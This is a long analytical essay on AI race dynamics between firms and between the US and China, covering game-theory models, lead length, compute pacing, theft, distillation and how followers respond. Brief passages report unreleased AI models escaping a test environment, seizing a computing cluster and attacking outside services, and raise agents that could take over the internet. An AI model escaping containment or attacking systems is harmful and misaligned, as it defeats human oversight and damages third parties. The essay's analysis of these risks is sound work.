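*Alpha* (α) is the rate at which a firm's profits grow as its own capability increases, and *beta* (β) is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability increases. With an alpha of 2 and a beta of 1, a firm earns about 22% more if its own capability rises by 0.1, and about 10% less if its rival's does. Alpha is always larger than beta, so both firms earn more when their capabilities rise by the same amount.

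The last quantity needed is the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make an endless race worth the same to the firms as it is under the actual risk. Fudenberg and Koh use it because the actual risk keeps changing as the frontier pulls away from safety.

They then look for equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on where the firms and the threshold currently stand. In a racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In a pacing equilibrium, firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g and run no risk. The effective hazard determines which of these equilibria can exist. The last column uses g = 0.5, alpha = 2 and beta = 1.

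| Effective hazard | Possible equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

Both cutoffs compare the hazard with the growth lost by pacing, which reduces a firm's speed by 1 − g. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the growth each firm loses if both pace instead of racing. When the hazard is below this cutoff, even two firms that trusted each other completely would prefer to race. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a leader at the threshold loses by pacing when its rival races regardless. β drops out because the rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not it paces. When the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

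Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt, where both prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. Some AI leaders describe their own position this way. The companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. When asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

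Pacing is easier to sustain, and racing is harder to sustain, when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater or firms are more patient. Patience matters because the worst dangers of a race come late. The firms in the worked examples are very impatient: they value a profit one unit of time away at only 5% of the same profit today. The examples are therefore better evidence of how the incentives work than of how strong they are in any real company.

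### Would the leader wait for the follower?

In a pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up. This adds no danger, because danger depends only on the frontier. The leader can either keep racing, which preserves its lead but takes both firms further into danger, or hold back until the follower catches up, after which the two can pace together.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example between the cutoffs, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a capability lead of 0.1. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Suppose the follower then keeps racing, so the leader has to start racing again too. The leader therefore races at once, because its expected future profits, discounted for time and risk and divided by its current earnings, are 0.3448 if it does and 0.3396 if it slows down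 temporarily.

The slowdown lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%, though, and if the follower paced after catching up, waiting would be worth 0.370. So the leader should wait even if it thinks the chance that the follower will pace is as low as 17%. The next table applies the paper's formulas to longer leads, with everything else the same.

| Lead in capability | Race at once | Wait, then both pace | Wait, then both race | Confidence the leader needs in order to wait |
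|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.345 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.345 | 0.344 | 0.335 | It never waits |

The longer the lead, the more the leader has to trust the follower before it will wait, and above a lead of about 0.29 it won't wait even for a follower that is certain to pace. Racing is worth the same in every row because the leader keeps whatever lead it has when both go at full speed. Waiting is worth less with a longer lead because the follower takes longer to catch up. In this example, the leader's profits stay flat during that time because its own progress only just offsets the follower's.

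A leader that is slightly ahead loses little by waiting, but one that is far ahead would give up a valuable lead. This is close to the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

The choice also depends on how far the frontier is above the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show this in a *phase diagram*, which maps what the leader does at each combination of the frontier's distance above the threshold (horizontal axis) and the lead (vertical axis). Racing moves the firms to the right, further from safety, with the lead unchanged. Pausing moves them down and to the left, because the lead shrinks while safety catches up.

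Below the threshold there is no danger yet, and the leader races up to it. Above the threshold, the leader pauses if it is only slightly past it and has only a small lead. With a longer lead, it may race briefly before pausing, or never pause. A proof in the paper's appendix shows that a longer lead can make a leader race when it would otherwise have paused, but never the reverse.

Far enough to the right in the diagram, the leader races forever, however large its lead, and so do two firms that are level. A pause at that point would have to be long, and the firms would face a serious hazard for most of it, so they would lose a lot of growth and still run much of the risk. If the hazard keeps rising with the distance above the threshold, as it does here, a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster. Impatient firms can still prefer to race, because they make more money before the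 disaster happens.

A leader will wait for its follower only if its lead is small enough, and that limit is lower if it starts late on safety. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold will wait for a follower up to 0.29 behind. If the frontier is already 0.3 above the threshold, the formulas give a limit of about 0.16.

When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold paces however long its lead is. The phase diagram uses a hazard just over the cutoff but still has a large area to the right where the leader never pauses. So even a hazard this great won't necessarily make a developer pause once its capabilities are far ahead of safety.

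### Why do the models disagree about a large lead?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the prize for winning is always 1, so extra capability is worth nothing to a leader that is going to win anyway, and it may as well use all of it to protect the prize. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, more capability always means more profit, and so does a wider gap, so the leader never has any capability to spare.

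The models also differ in what happens to a leader that holds back. In the first, the leader takes precautions and still finishes first, while in the second it loses its lead and gains a safer market that it shares with an equal. Many people who want a lead for the sake of safety seem to have the first outcome in mind. Amodei, for instance, spoke of spending part of a lead, which implies that some of it would be left.

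The models also differ in where safety comes from. A team in the first can get as much safety as it likes by going slower, while the firms in the second can only wait for a threshold that rises at the same speed whatever they do. The second model leaves out an important possibility, that a leader with plenty of money and compute could pay for safety research and make the threshold rise faster. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this would help, because a higher g favours pacing, but it might not be enough. In their version with a steadily rising hazard, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

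*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes the extreme case of a long lead, a firm with no rival. In this model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, but it faces no further risk and keeps earning from what it has built. A firm with no rival continues until the risk of going further outweighs the percentage by which doing so would raise its profits. Two competing firms always take the frontier at least that far. So even an unlimited lead wouldn't make a profit-seeking firm completely safe, because competition was only one of its reasons for taking risks.

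In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development among three equally matched labs. Each lab has two reasons to go faster than the common speed that would best serve all three together. It wants to win a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the labs race and about 4% at the common speed. Removing only the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap. In a scenario where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, it closes 69% of the corresponding gap.

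This seems to support the idea that a leader who felt secure would slow down. But each cause's share of the gap depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first scenario and 44% in the second. Gan also assumed how fast labs race and set the strength of their response to the prize to match, rather than measuring it. And giving one lab a long lead is different from removing the contest for everyone, because the leader may stop worrying about the prize but its rivals won't.

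Which model is more accurate depends on what the leader wants. A government that wants to be first to a particular military capability is something like the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*. Once it is sure of getting there first, it gains little from getting there sooner, and it can use the remaining time to make the system reliable. A company that earns more with each improvement, and has investors who expect it to, is much more like the leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. American AI policy mostly gives the lead to companies. They could be two years ahead of China, with the time Amodei wanted for interpretability, and still lose more than they gain from each month they wait.

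## How large a lead is enough, and does it matter how it is gained?

A leader can gain a month on its rival by going faster or by slowing the rival down, but the two leave it with different amounts of time to make advanced AI safe.

### Two ways to double a lead

In a hypothetical timeline, the leader will reach a dangerous capability 24 months from now, and a less careful rival will reach it 30 months from now. The leader wants to know how to make a system with that capability safe before the rival has one, so it must finish its safety research within 30 months.

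| What happens | Leader arrives | Rival arrives (the deadline) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| The leader speeds up by six months | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| The leader slows the rival by six months | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| The leader speeds up by six months and the rival copies some of its work | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |

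The leader can double its lead either by speeding up or by slowing the rival. If it speeds up, the deadline stays at month 30, so it gains six months with the dangerous system but loses six months before the system exists. Slowing the rival moves the deadline to month 36 without shortening the time before the system exists.

If the leader's progress also helps the rival, speeding up can bring the deadline closer. When the rival copies the leader's work, speeding up lengthens the lead from six months to nine but leaves the leader three fewer months to finish.

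People outside the leading company depend even more on the dates. Regulators, independent researchers and hospitals with old software usually can't work with the company's unreleased models, so they gain little from a long period in which only that company has the dangerous system.

American policy proposals often combine the two approaches. In a 2026 report on the automation of AI research, the think tank IFP makes seven recommendations for extending the US lead to allow more time to manage the risks. Four concern chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation, and would mostly slow China down. One would protect American models from theft. The other two would help the US build power supplies and data centres, which gives more time for safety only if developers use the extra computing power for safety work. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which relies on similar measures.

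It is hard to say how long a chip shortage would delay a rival. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links growth in AI capability to growth in compute, assuming that compute limits progress and research labour doesn't. The paper includes the caveat that its model would stop working if AI began to speed up its own development without needing more chips. A rival might also respond to controls by investing more in its own chip industry, which would shorten the delay.

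### Is safety work worth more on better models?

The best argument for speeding up is that researchers may learn more from a month of safety work on advanced models than from a month on weaker ones. Amodei gives this as his reason for supporting a slowdown now when he thought one made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so he says that studying them to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology with "experiments on bacteria".

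Better models can also do some of the safety research. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But this was a single problem with a measurable score, and the results of much safety research are harder to measure.

The timeline shows how much this argument could matter. Suppose a month of work before the dangerous capability arrives counts as 1, and a month with the dangerous system counts as w. If nothing changes, the leader gets 24 + 6w of work done by the deadline. If it speeds up, it gets 18 + 12w, which is better whenever w is above 1. If it speeds up and the rival copies some of its work, it gets 18 + 9w, which is better than not speeding up only if w is above 2. If it slows the rival instead, it gets 24 + 12w, which is more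 than it gets by speeding up, whatever the value of w.

When w is 3, for example, the leader gets 42 if nothing changes, 54 if it speeds up, 45 if it speeds up and the rival copies, and 60 if it slows the rival. So a leader that cannot slow its rival could reasonably speed up, provided it can keep the rival from copying its work and actually stops to use the time it gains.

The drawback is that the dangerous system exists throughout those extra months, and a lead over rivals doesn't protect against accidents with it. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the company's test environment, took over one of its computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

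A leader could try to avoid the problem by hurrying to a point just short of the dangerous capability and stopping there, which would give it many months to study models that are nearly as informative as the dangerous ones and much safer. But it would need to know where the danger begins. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. If he's right, developers are already about as close as they should get. He also calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, so researchers no longer have to wait for better models to learn something useful. The argument for speeding up is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023.

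AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. She concludes that AI has probably already made the company's progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, that research will be only as far along when each new capability arrives as it would have been without AI's help.

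### Can the US slow down and stay ahead?

In an October 2026 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether the US lead is large enough to allow it. He uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs spend on it, while still deploying AI widely. He concludes that the lead is probably large enough, because the US's nine-to-one advantage in compute, which he thinks puts it several years ahead, matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

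Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes a leading American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed scales this way, a lab that takes some of its chips off research loses a smaller share of its research speed than of its chips. The American lab could use only 29% of its compute for research and still match a Chinese lab that used all of its own.

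Parrack also suggests that the US could extend its lead while pacing by using, for example, twice as much compute on research as China does. A single lab whose rival puts all its compute into research would need 57% of its own compute to do this, leaving 43% for safety, security and customers. If research speed still grows with the square root of compute, the lab's research would be about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, and its lead would grow by about five months a year.

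Because of the same pattern, a lab can free more compute by slowing its research than by pausing it, for the same loss of progress. A lab whose research is 1.9 times as fast as its rival's could pause that research 47% of the time and still keep pace. If it instead ran the research continuously on fewer chips, it could keep pace while freeing 71% of its compute, although its staff would still have to divide their time.

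Compute also determines how much AI a country can use. If American and Chinese models stayed equally good, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers and put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for other uses, since (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17. Parity between the two countries' models is therefore less alarming for the US than it sounds. But Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the American advantage also helps Chinese models spread.

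Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier lab might avoid such setbacks. That's plausible, but a lab that lost two months a year to accidents would still get further than one that halved its research speed.

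Other estimates of the compute gap are somewhat smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, or about 6.4 to one. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the ratio at roughly seven to one in November 2026. If the gap between individual labs shrank in line with RAND's figure, the American lab would need 40% of its compute to keep up, instead of 29%, which would still leave it 60% to spare.

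Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail: China might pool its compute when the US can't, export controls might fail while the US is going slowly, and the US might accidentally lose its lead.

Pooling could be a serious problem, because an American lab's advantage over a Chinese lab is much smaller than the national advantage. If the Chinese lab now has less than 29% of China's compute, a single project that pooled all of it would have more than the leading American lab. The US would still have nine times as much as China, but its companies couldn't easily combine theirs. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support. But to pool everything, China would have to take compute away from every other user. If it pooled half, the American lab would still have more as long as its Chinese counterpart now has at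 least about 14% of China's compute.

A leader that slows down relies more heavily on export controls. If the American lab had only twice its rival's compute, it would need half of its compute to keep up, and with equal compute it would have none to spare. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have already ended up in China despite the controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group compares strict enforcement with a more transactional approach to China, and thinks the US will probably end up somewhere between them.

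China would find it hard to make up the difference with its own chips, though. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, will still be behind the cutting edge in 2027 and 2028. Turning a breakthrough there into full data centres would take time, which the US could use to speed up again. Smuggling is a more immediate danger because it is faster and harder to detect.

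The worry is that if the US loses its lead by accident, it might never get it back. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that the US could always catch up in Cold War missiles by building more, whereas a lead in AI might keep growing by itself.

This is a good reason not to use up all but the last few weeks of a lead, but it leaves room for a shorter slowdown. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that a one-month slowdown, for example, wouldn't risk losing the lead to China. A lab that slows down by moving compute away from research can also move it back if the lead starts to shrink faster than expected. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) agrees that the US has room to slow down, but argues that it should get serious about securing Chinese restraint in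 return.

### When the rival can take the lead's contents

These calculations assume China has to do its own research. If it can steal a model's *weights* (the numbers a developer produces by training it), copy the methods behind it, or distil its outputs, the American lead is what Parrack calls "functionally illusory".

A leader's safety margin can't be longer than the time its rival needs to get a copy. Suppose the leader in the timeline speeds up and reaches the dangerous capability in month 18, a year before the rival could get there alone. If the rival steals the model two months later, the deadline is month 20. At its old pace, the leader would have reached the capability in month 24, and an equally quick theft would have put the deadline at month 26. Without better security, every month the leader gains by going faster brings the deadline a month closer, and the leader's margin stays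 at two months.

The same thing happens in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. As a commenter on Abu Baker's post recalls, China is about six months behind in mid-2026, but only two months behind after it steals a leading American model.

Distillation is usually slower than theft, because a company has to collect the better model's outputs and then train on them. But a leader can't prevent it by securing the weights alone, since any model it sells to the public produces outputs. The leader can also try to detect and block customers who collect outputs on a large scale. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

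Stopping leaks could greatly extend the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which smuggled chips and stolen advances keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five. On those figures, better security and enforcement could add about three years to the lead without any American developer going faster. This may be optimistic, since most estimates of the present gap are under a year. Still, it suggests that a government wanting time for safety should consider security before speed. Parrack lists time to improve security as one of the benefits of pacing.

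Copying does mean that a leader loses less of its lead by slowing down. If a rival gains three months when the leader speeds up by six, the rival may lose about three months when the leader slows by six, because it has less to copy. A leader that delayed its arrival from month 24 to month 30 would push the rival's arrival from month 30 to month 33 and keep a three-month lead. Without copying, the delay would use up the whole lead.

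*America First*, a 2026 essay on whether the US could pace AI alone, starts from the view that no other country can produce a frontier model. It points out that the US needs to coordinate with China only if China would otherwise overtake it. A rival that relies on copying would find it difficult to overtake the US, at least until it learned to do the research itself.

### How many months are enough?

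In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks people who want the US to lead in AI which capabilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long. Published figures for how much time safety work needs give only a rough answer.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, let an auditor check it, and move some of it away from making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses to make models more capable from 64% to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, which includes safety, rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and would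 use the year to set up a longer-lasting policy.

| Source | Time | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | An extra one to two years | Greatly reducing the risk before models reach critical capability |
| Larsen and Dean | Probably more than one year | Preventing an AI takeover |
| Lifland | Many years | Making the risk very small |
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months | A hoped-for US lead in 2028, with no safety task attached |

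These figures are informed guesses, and they differ partly because their authors want different amounts of safety. But all are longer than the present American lead in model capability. Wang puts that lead at six to nine months. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese models were behind by "several months or more". The commenter on Abu Baker's post found a gap of six months between the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first American model to beat its score on an index of AI capability.

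The US could still get a year of extra time without using up a year of lead, because it has much more compute. Suppose a Chinese lab uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example. An American lab with 3.5 times as much compute would need only 18% of its own to keep pace. Under the 15% cap, the American lab's research would be about 0.9 times as fast as the Chinese lab's, so it would lose only about a month of its lead in a year. This calculation relies on Parrack's rough estimate of research speed and assumes that China doesn't steal the results.

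A longer lead eventually stops adding much safety. Suppose a leader expects its safety work to take six months, but could be wrong about how long the work will take and how long its lead is. In the next table, both errors follow bell curves, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of four months for the work and three months for the lead. The numbers are invented.

| Estimated lead | Chance of finishing in time | Chance if the leader knew the lead exactly |
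|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 50% |
| 9 months | 73% | 77% |
| 12 months | 88% | 93% |
| 18 months | 99% | Over 99% |
| 24 months | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Extending the lead from 6 to 12 months raises the chance of finishing by 38 percentage points. Extending it from 12 to 18 months adds 11 points, and from 18 to 24 adds less than one. A leader that gained those last six months by speeding up would bring the dangerous capability six months closer for almost no benefit.

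A leader that knows very little about its rival needs a much larger lead. With the errors in the table, a leader needs a lead of about 14 months to be 95% sure of finishing. If the typical error in its estimate of the lead is ten months instead of three, it needs almost 24. An error of that size is possible if the rival has a secret project and an unknown number of smuggled chips. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an older essay in favour of a large American lead, argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". That is nearly true for a leader this uncertain. If Brose is right that a lost lead may never be regained, the leader might want to be more than 95% sure.

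Even then, the 24 months would be enough only because the work in this example should take about six. If it takes many years, as Lifland thinks, 24 months would be far too short.

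## How does a competitor that is falling behind respond?

A follower that sees the gap growing may give up, cut safety to go faster, copy the leader, or try to stop the leader by sabotage or force. Giving up leaves the leader more time for safety work, copying leaves it less, and cutting safety or attacking puts both sides in more danger. The follower's choice depends mainly on how far behind it is, how much it fears the leader's victory, and what would happen to it if it gave up.

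### Giving up

Economists have mostly studied followers in patent races, where firms pay for research but only the first to make a discovery gets anything. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that even a tiny lead can end such a race. In their model, the patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research costs but not two firms', and the more research a firm has done, the more likely it is to make the discovery.

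In an invented example, a patent is worth 100, the leader has a 51% chance of getting it and the follower 49%, and each expects to spend 60 before one of them wins. If both continue to the end, both expect a loss. But the remaining cost falls as the research advances, and money already spent no longer affects the decision. Once the remaining cost is 50, the leader expects to gain 1 by continuing and the follower expects to lose 1, so the leader will stay and the follower will quit. The follower can predict this, so it quits immediately, even though its chances are almost as good as the leader's.

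A follower that might overtake the leader has a reason to stay in the race. In another version of the model, the research has two stages, and a lucky follower can finish the first stage before the leader does. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, and the follower drops out only when the leader is far enough ahead. Delays in learning about a rival's progress have a similar effect, because the follower may catch up before the leader notices and reacts.

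*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that when luck affects progress, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same for a two-stage race.

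The best theoretical argument for a very long lead is probably that a follower that loses hope slows down, which lets the leader ease off too. This holds only if losing is worth nothing and overtaking is unlikely. But a company with the second-best AI model can still sell it, and a follower might overtake the leader with a new algorithm or a stolen model. A government may also want its own AI even if the project loses money.

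A firm that quits a patent race also has little to fear from the winner's discovery, whereas a developer that quits an AI race would still suffer if the leader's system caused a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all contest in which the competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a developer could launch an equally dangerous one first to win a prize worth 10. The developer faces the same 30% risk either way, so its expected gain from launching first is 0.7 × 10 = 7, whether it would lose 100 or a million in a catastrophe.

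That result assumes the two systems are equally dangerous. If the developer is behind and its rushed system would carry a 50% risk, launching first gains it 0.5 × 10 = 5 but adds 20 percentage points of risk. It should hold back if it would lose more than 25 in a catastrophe. So a shared hazard can restrain a follower, but only if the follower recognizes that its own system would be more dangerous than the leader's.

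The follower may also have a reason to hurry even if it would like both sides to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the follower slowed down, the leader would only become less willing to wait for it.

A follower might also want something in return for giving up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

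### Cutting corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a follower takes dangerous shortcuts. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and has a chance of moving up a level each period. A state can wait to learn more or deploy what it has. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works.

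The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both −1. To see what tempts a follower, suppose that waiting would mean certain defeat, which is a simplification of their model. A rushed deployment has a chance w of winning and a chance d of disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. Winning improves the follower's payoff by e, while a disaster worsens it by 1 − e. The gamble is therefore worth taking if

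we > d(1 − e)

If the chance of disaster is 11%, a follower with an enmity of 0.3 needs at least a 26% chance of winning before it will gamble, while one with an enmity of 0.6 needs about 7%.

In the full model, followers that have little chance of winning or don't much mind losing hold back from cutting corners on safety, and the first group does so even if hostile. A hostile follower that is behind but still capable does cut corners. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can still win, but only by cheating. If this follower catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can then get the same performance from technology it understands better. The total risk of disaster is therefore higher when a hostile, capable follower is behind than when the race is close. With a weaker or less hostile follower, the close race is riskier.

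The leader may then take more risks as well, to win before the follower causes a disaster.

This means the danger from a hostile follower can rise as the leader's lead grows, and fall only when the follower loses hope. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so a government can't use it to work out how many months ahead that point is. China's best models are months behind the American ones, so China looks much more like the capable follower than the one that has lost hope. Pursuing the largest possible lead could keep the leader in the most dangerous range for years, and that range gets wider if the pursuit also makes the follower more hostile.

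Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology slightly safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the follower holds back only if its rushed version would have more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research cut that chance from 18% to 16%, the follower would deploy, and the overall risk would go up. A leader that wants to share safety research with a hostile rival may therefore do better to wait until the research greatly reduces the chance of disaster. Lowering enmity never increases the risk in the model.

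### What people did in an experimental race

There is little evidence about how real people behave when they fall behind in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the points.

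Only players who won or tied risked losing everything. Their risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

The experiment builds on a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). When the final prize matters most and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe at any risk above 33%, but safe behaviour spreads only above 78%. The model therefore predicts that people will behave very differently at 60% risk than at 90%. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, safe developers do better.

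Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Unsafe play was about as common in the 60% group as in the 90% group, and players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. Unsafe play did differ in a 10% group that the researchers added later, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it was higher or lower.

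The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that players copied each other. In the most detailed analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect of being ahead was much less certain. In the next table, a negative number means that players chose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were.

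| Analysis | Ignoring the player's first move | Including the player's first move |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.106 | +0.065 |
| Allowing the effect to vary with both players' last moves | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |

Only the last result is statistically significant at the 5% level, and only barely. It means that when both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead cut the odds of Unsafe by about a quarter. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate is positive (0.17), so the estimated odds of Unsafe rise with each step ahead. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that people respond to unsafe play with unsafe play than that falling behind makes them reckless.

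No player started with a lead. Players got ahead partly by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of the habits that put them ahead. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

The risk was also private, so an unsafe player could ruin only itself. A player who finished behind faced no setback at all, so someone with no hope of winning could choose Unsafe every time and collect the extra points. A developer losing an AI race would still suffer from a catastrophe it caused. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results hold when the risk is private, except that nobody needs to deploy early to forestall a reckless rival. That is reassuring about the theory, but it doesn't show how people would act if their choices could ruin everyone.

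*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, much as the theory of the reckless follower predicts. But when the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano's behavior was almost the same in every position.

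These results are weak evidence of how a real company would behave. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, small model, which recalled 97% of the rules but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Instructions in the prompt also changed the players' behaviour far more than their position in the race did. The results would matter more if companies began letting AI agents make such decisions.

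### Copying the leader and doing without it

A follower is likely to copy the leader when copying is much cheaper than research and the leader can't prevent it. The follower can then stay close without giving up or taking many risks of its own.

Copying also makes speed less valuable to the leader. Gan models the extreme case, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No lab can get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its research adds, so three competing labs spend 69 months in the most dangerous stage instead of 18. Real copying is slower and less complete, and it mostly goes one way, so the follower can still hope to take the lead.

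How much Chinese developers depend on copying is disputed. Anthropic thinks distillation is an important reason why they have kept up. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls this one of Anthropic's unfounded assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI, May 2026). But he mostly discusses how broad rules against distillation could harm American developers, and he doesn't estimate how much China gains from distillation.

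Chinese developers have also competed in ways that don't require being first. Recent Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were close to the American frontier, free to download and much cheaper to run, according to a JPMorgan analysis quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a September article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. A follower that can win customers this way has less reason to take desperate risks or to give up.

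Export controls give China another reason to avoid depending on the leader. Ding warns that they may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead it to rearrange its supply chains so that future controls have less effect. China also retaliated in 2023 by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

It is hard to know how much of China's effort is a response to the controls, because its government was already investing heavily in chips before the US tightened the controls in October 2022. The controls do seem to have hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. By the estimate Anthropic cites, Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, so greater effort hasn't yet closed the gap.

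Ding's objection is therefore mainly about the long run. He expects AI to take ten years or more to change the balance of power, based on the history of electricity and other general-purpose technologies. In that case, China has time to build its own chip industry and the controls may achieve little. But if AI soon speeds up its own development, delaying China by a few years could matter enormously. He gives this possibility little weight, which is the weakest part of his argument.

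### How the lead looks from behind

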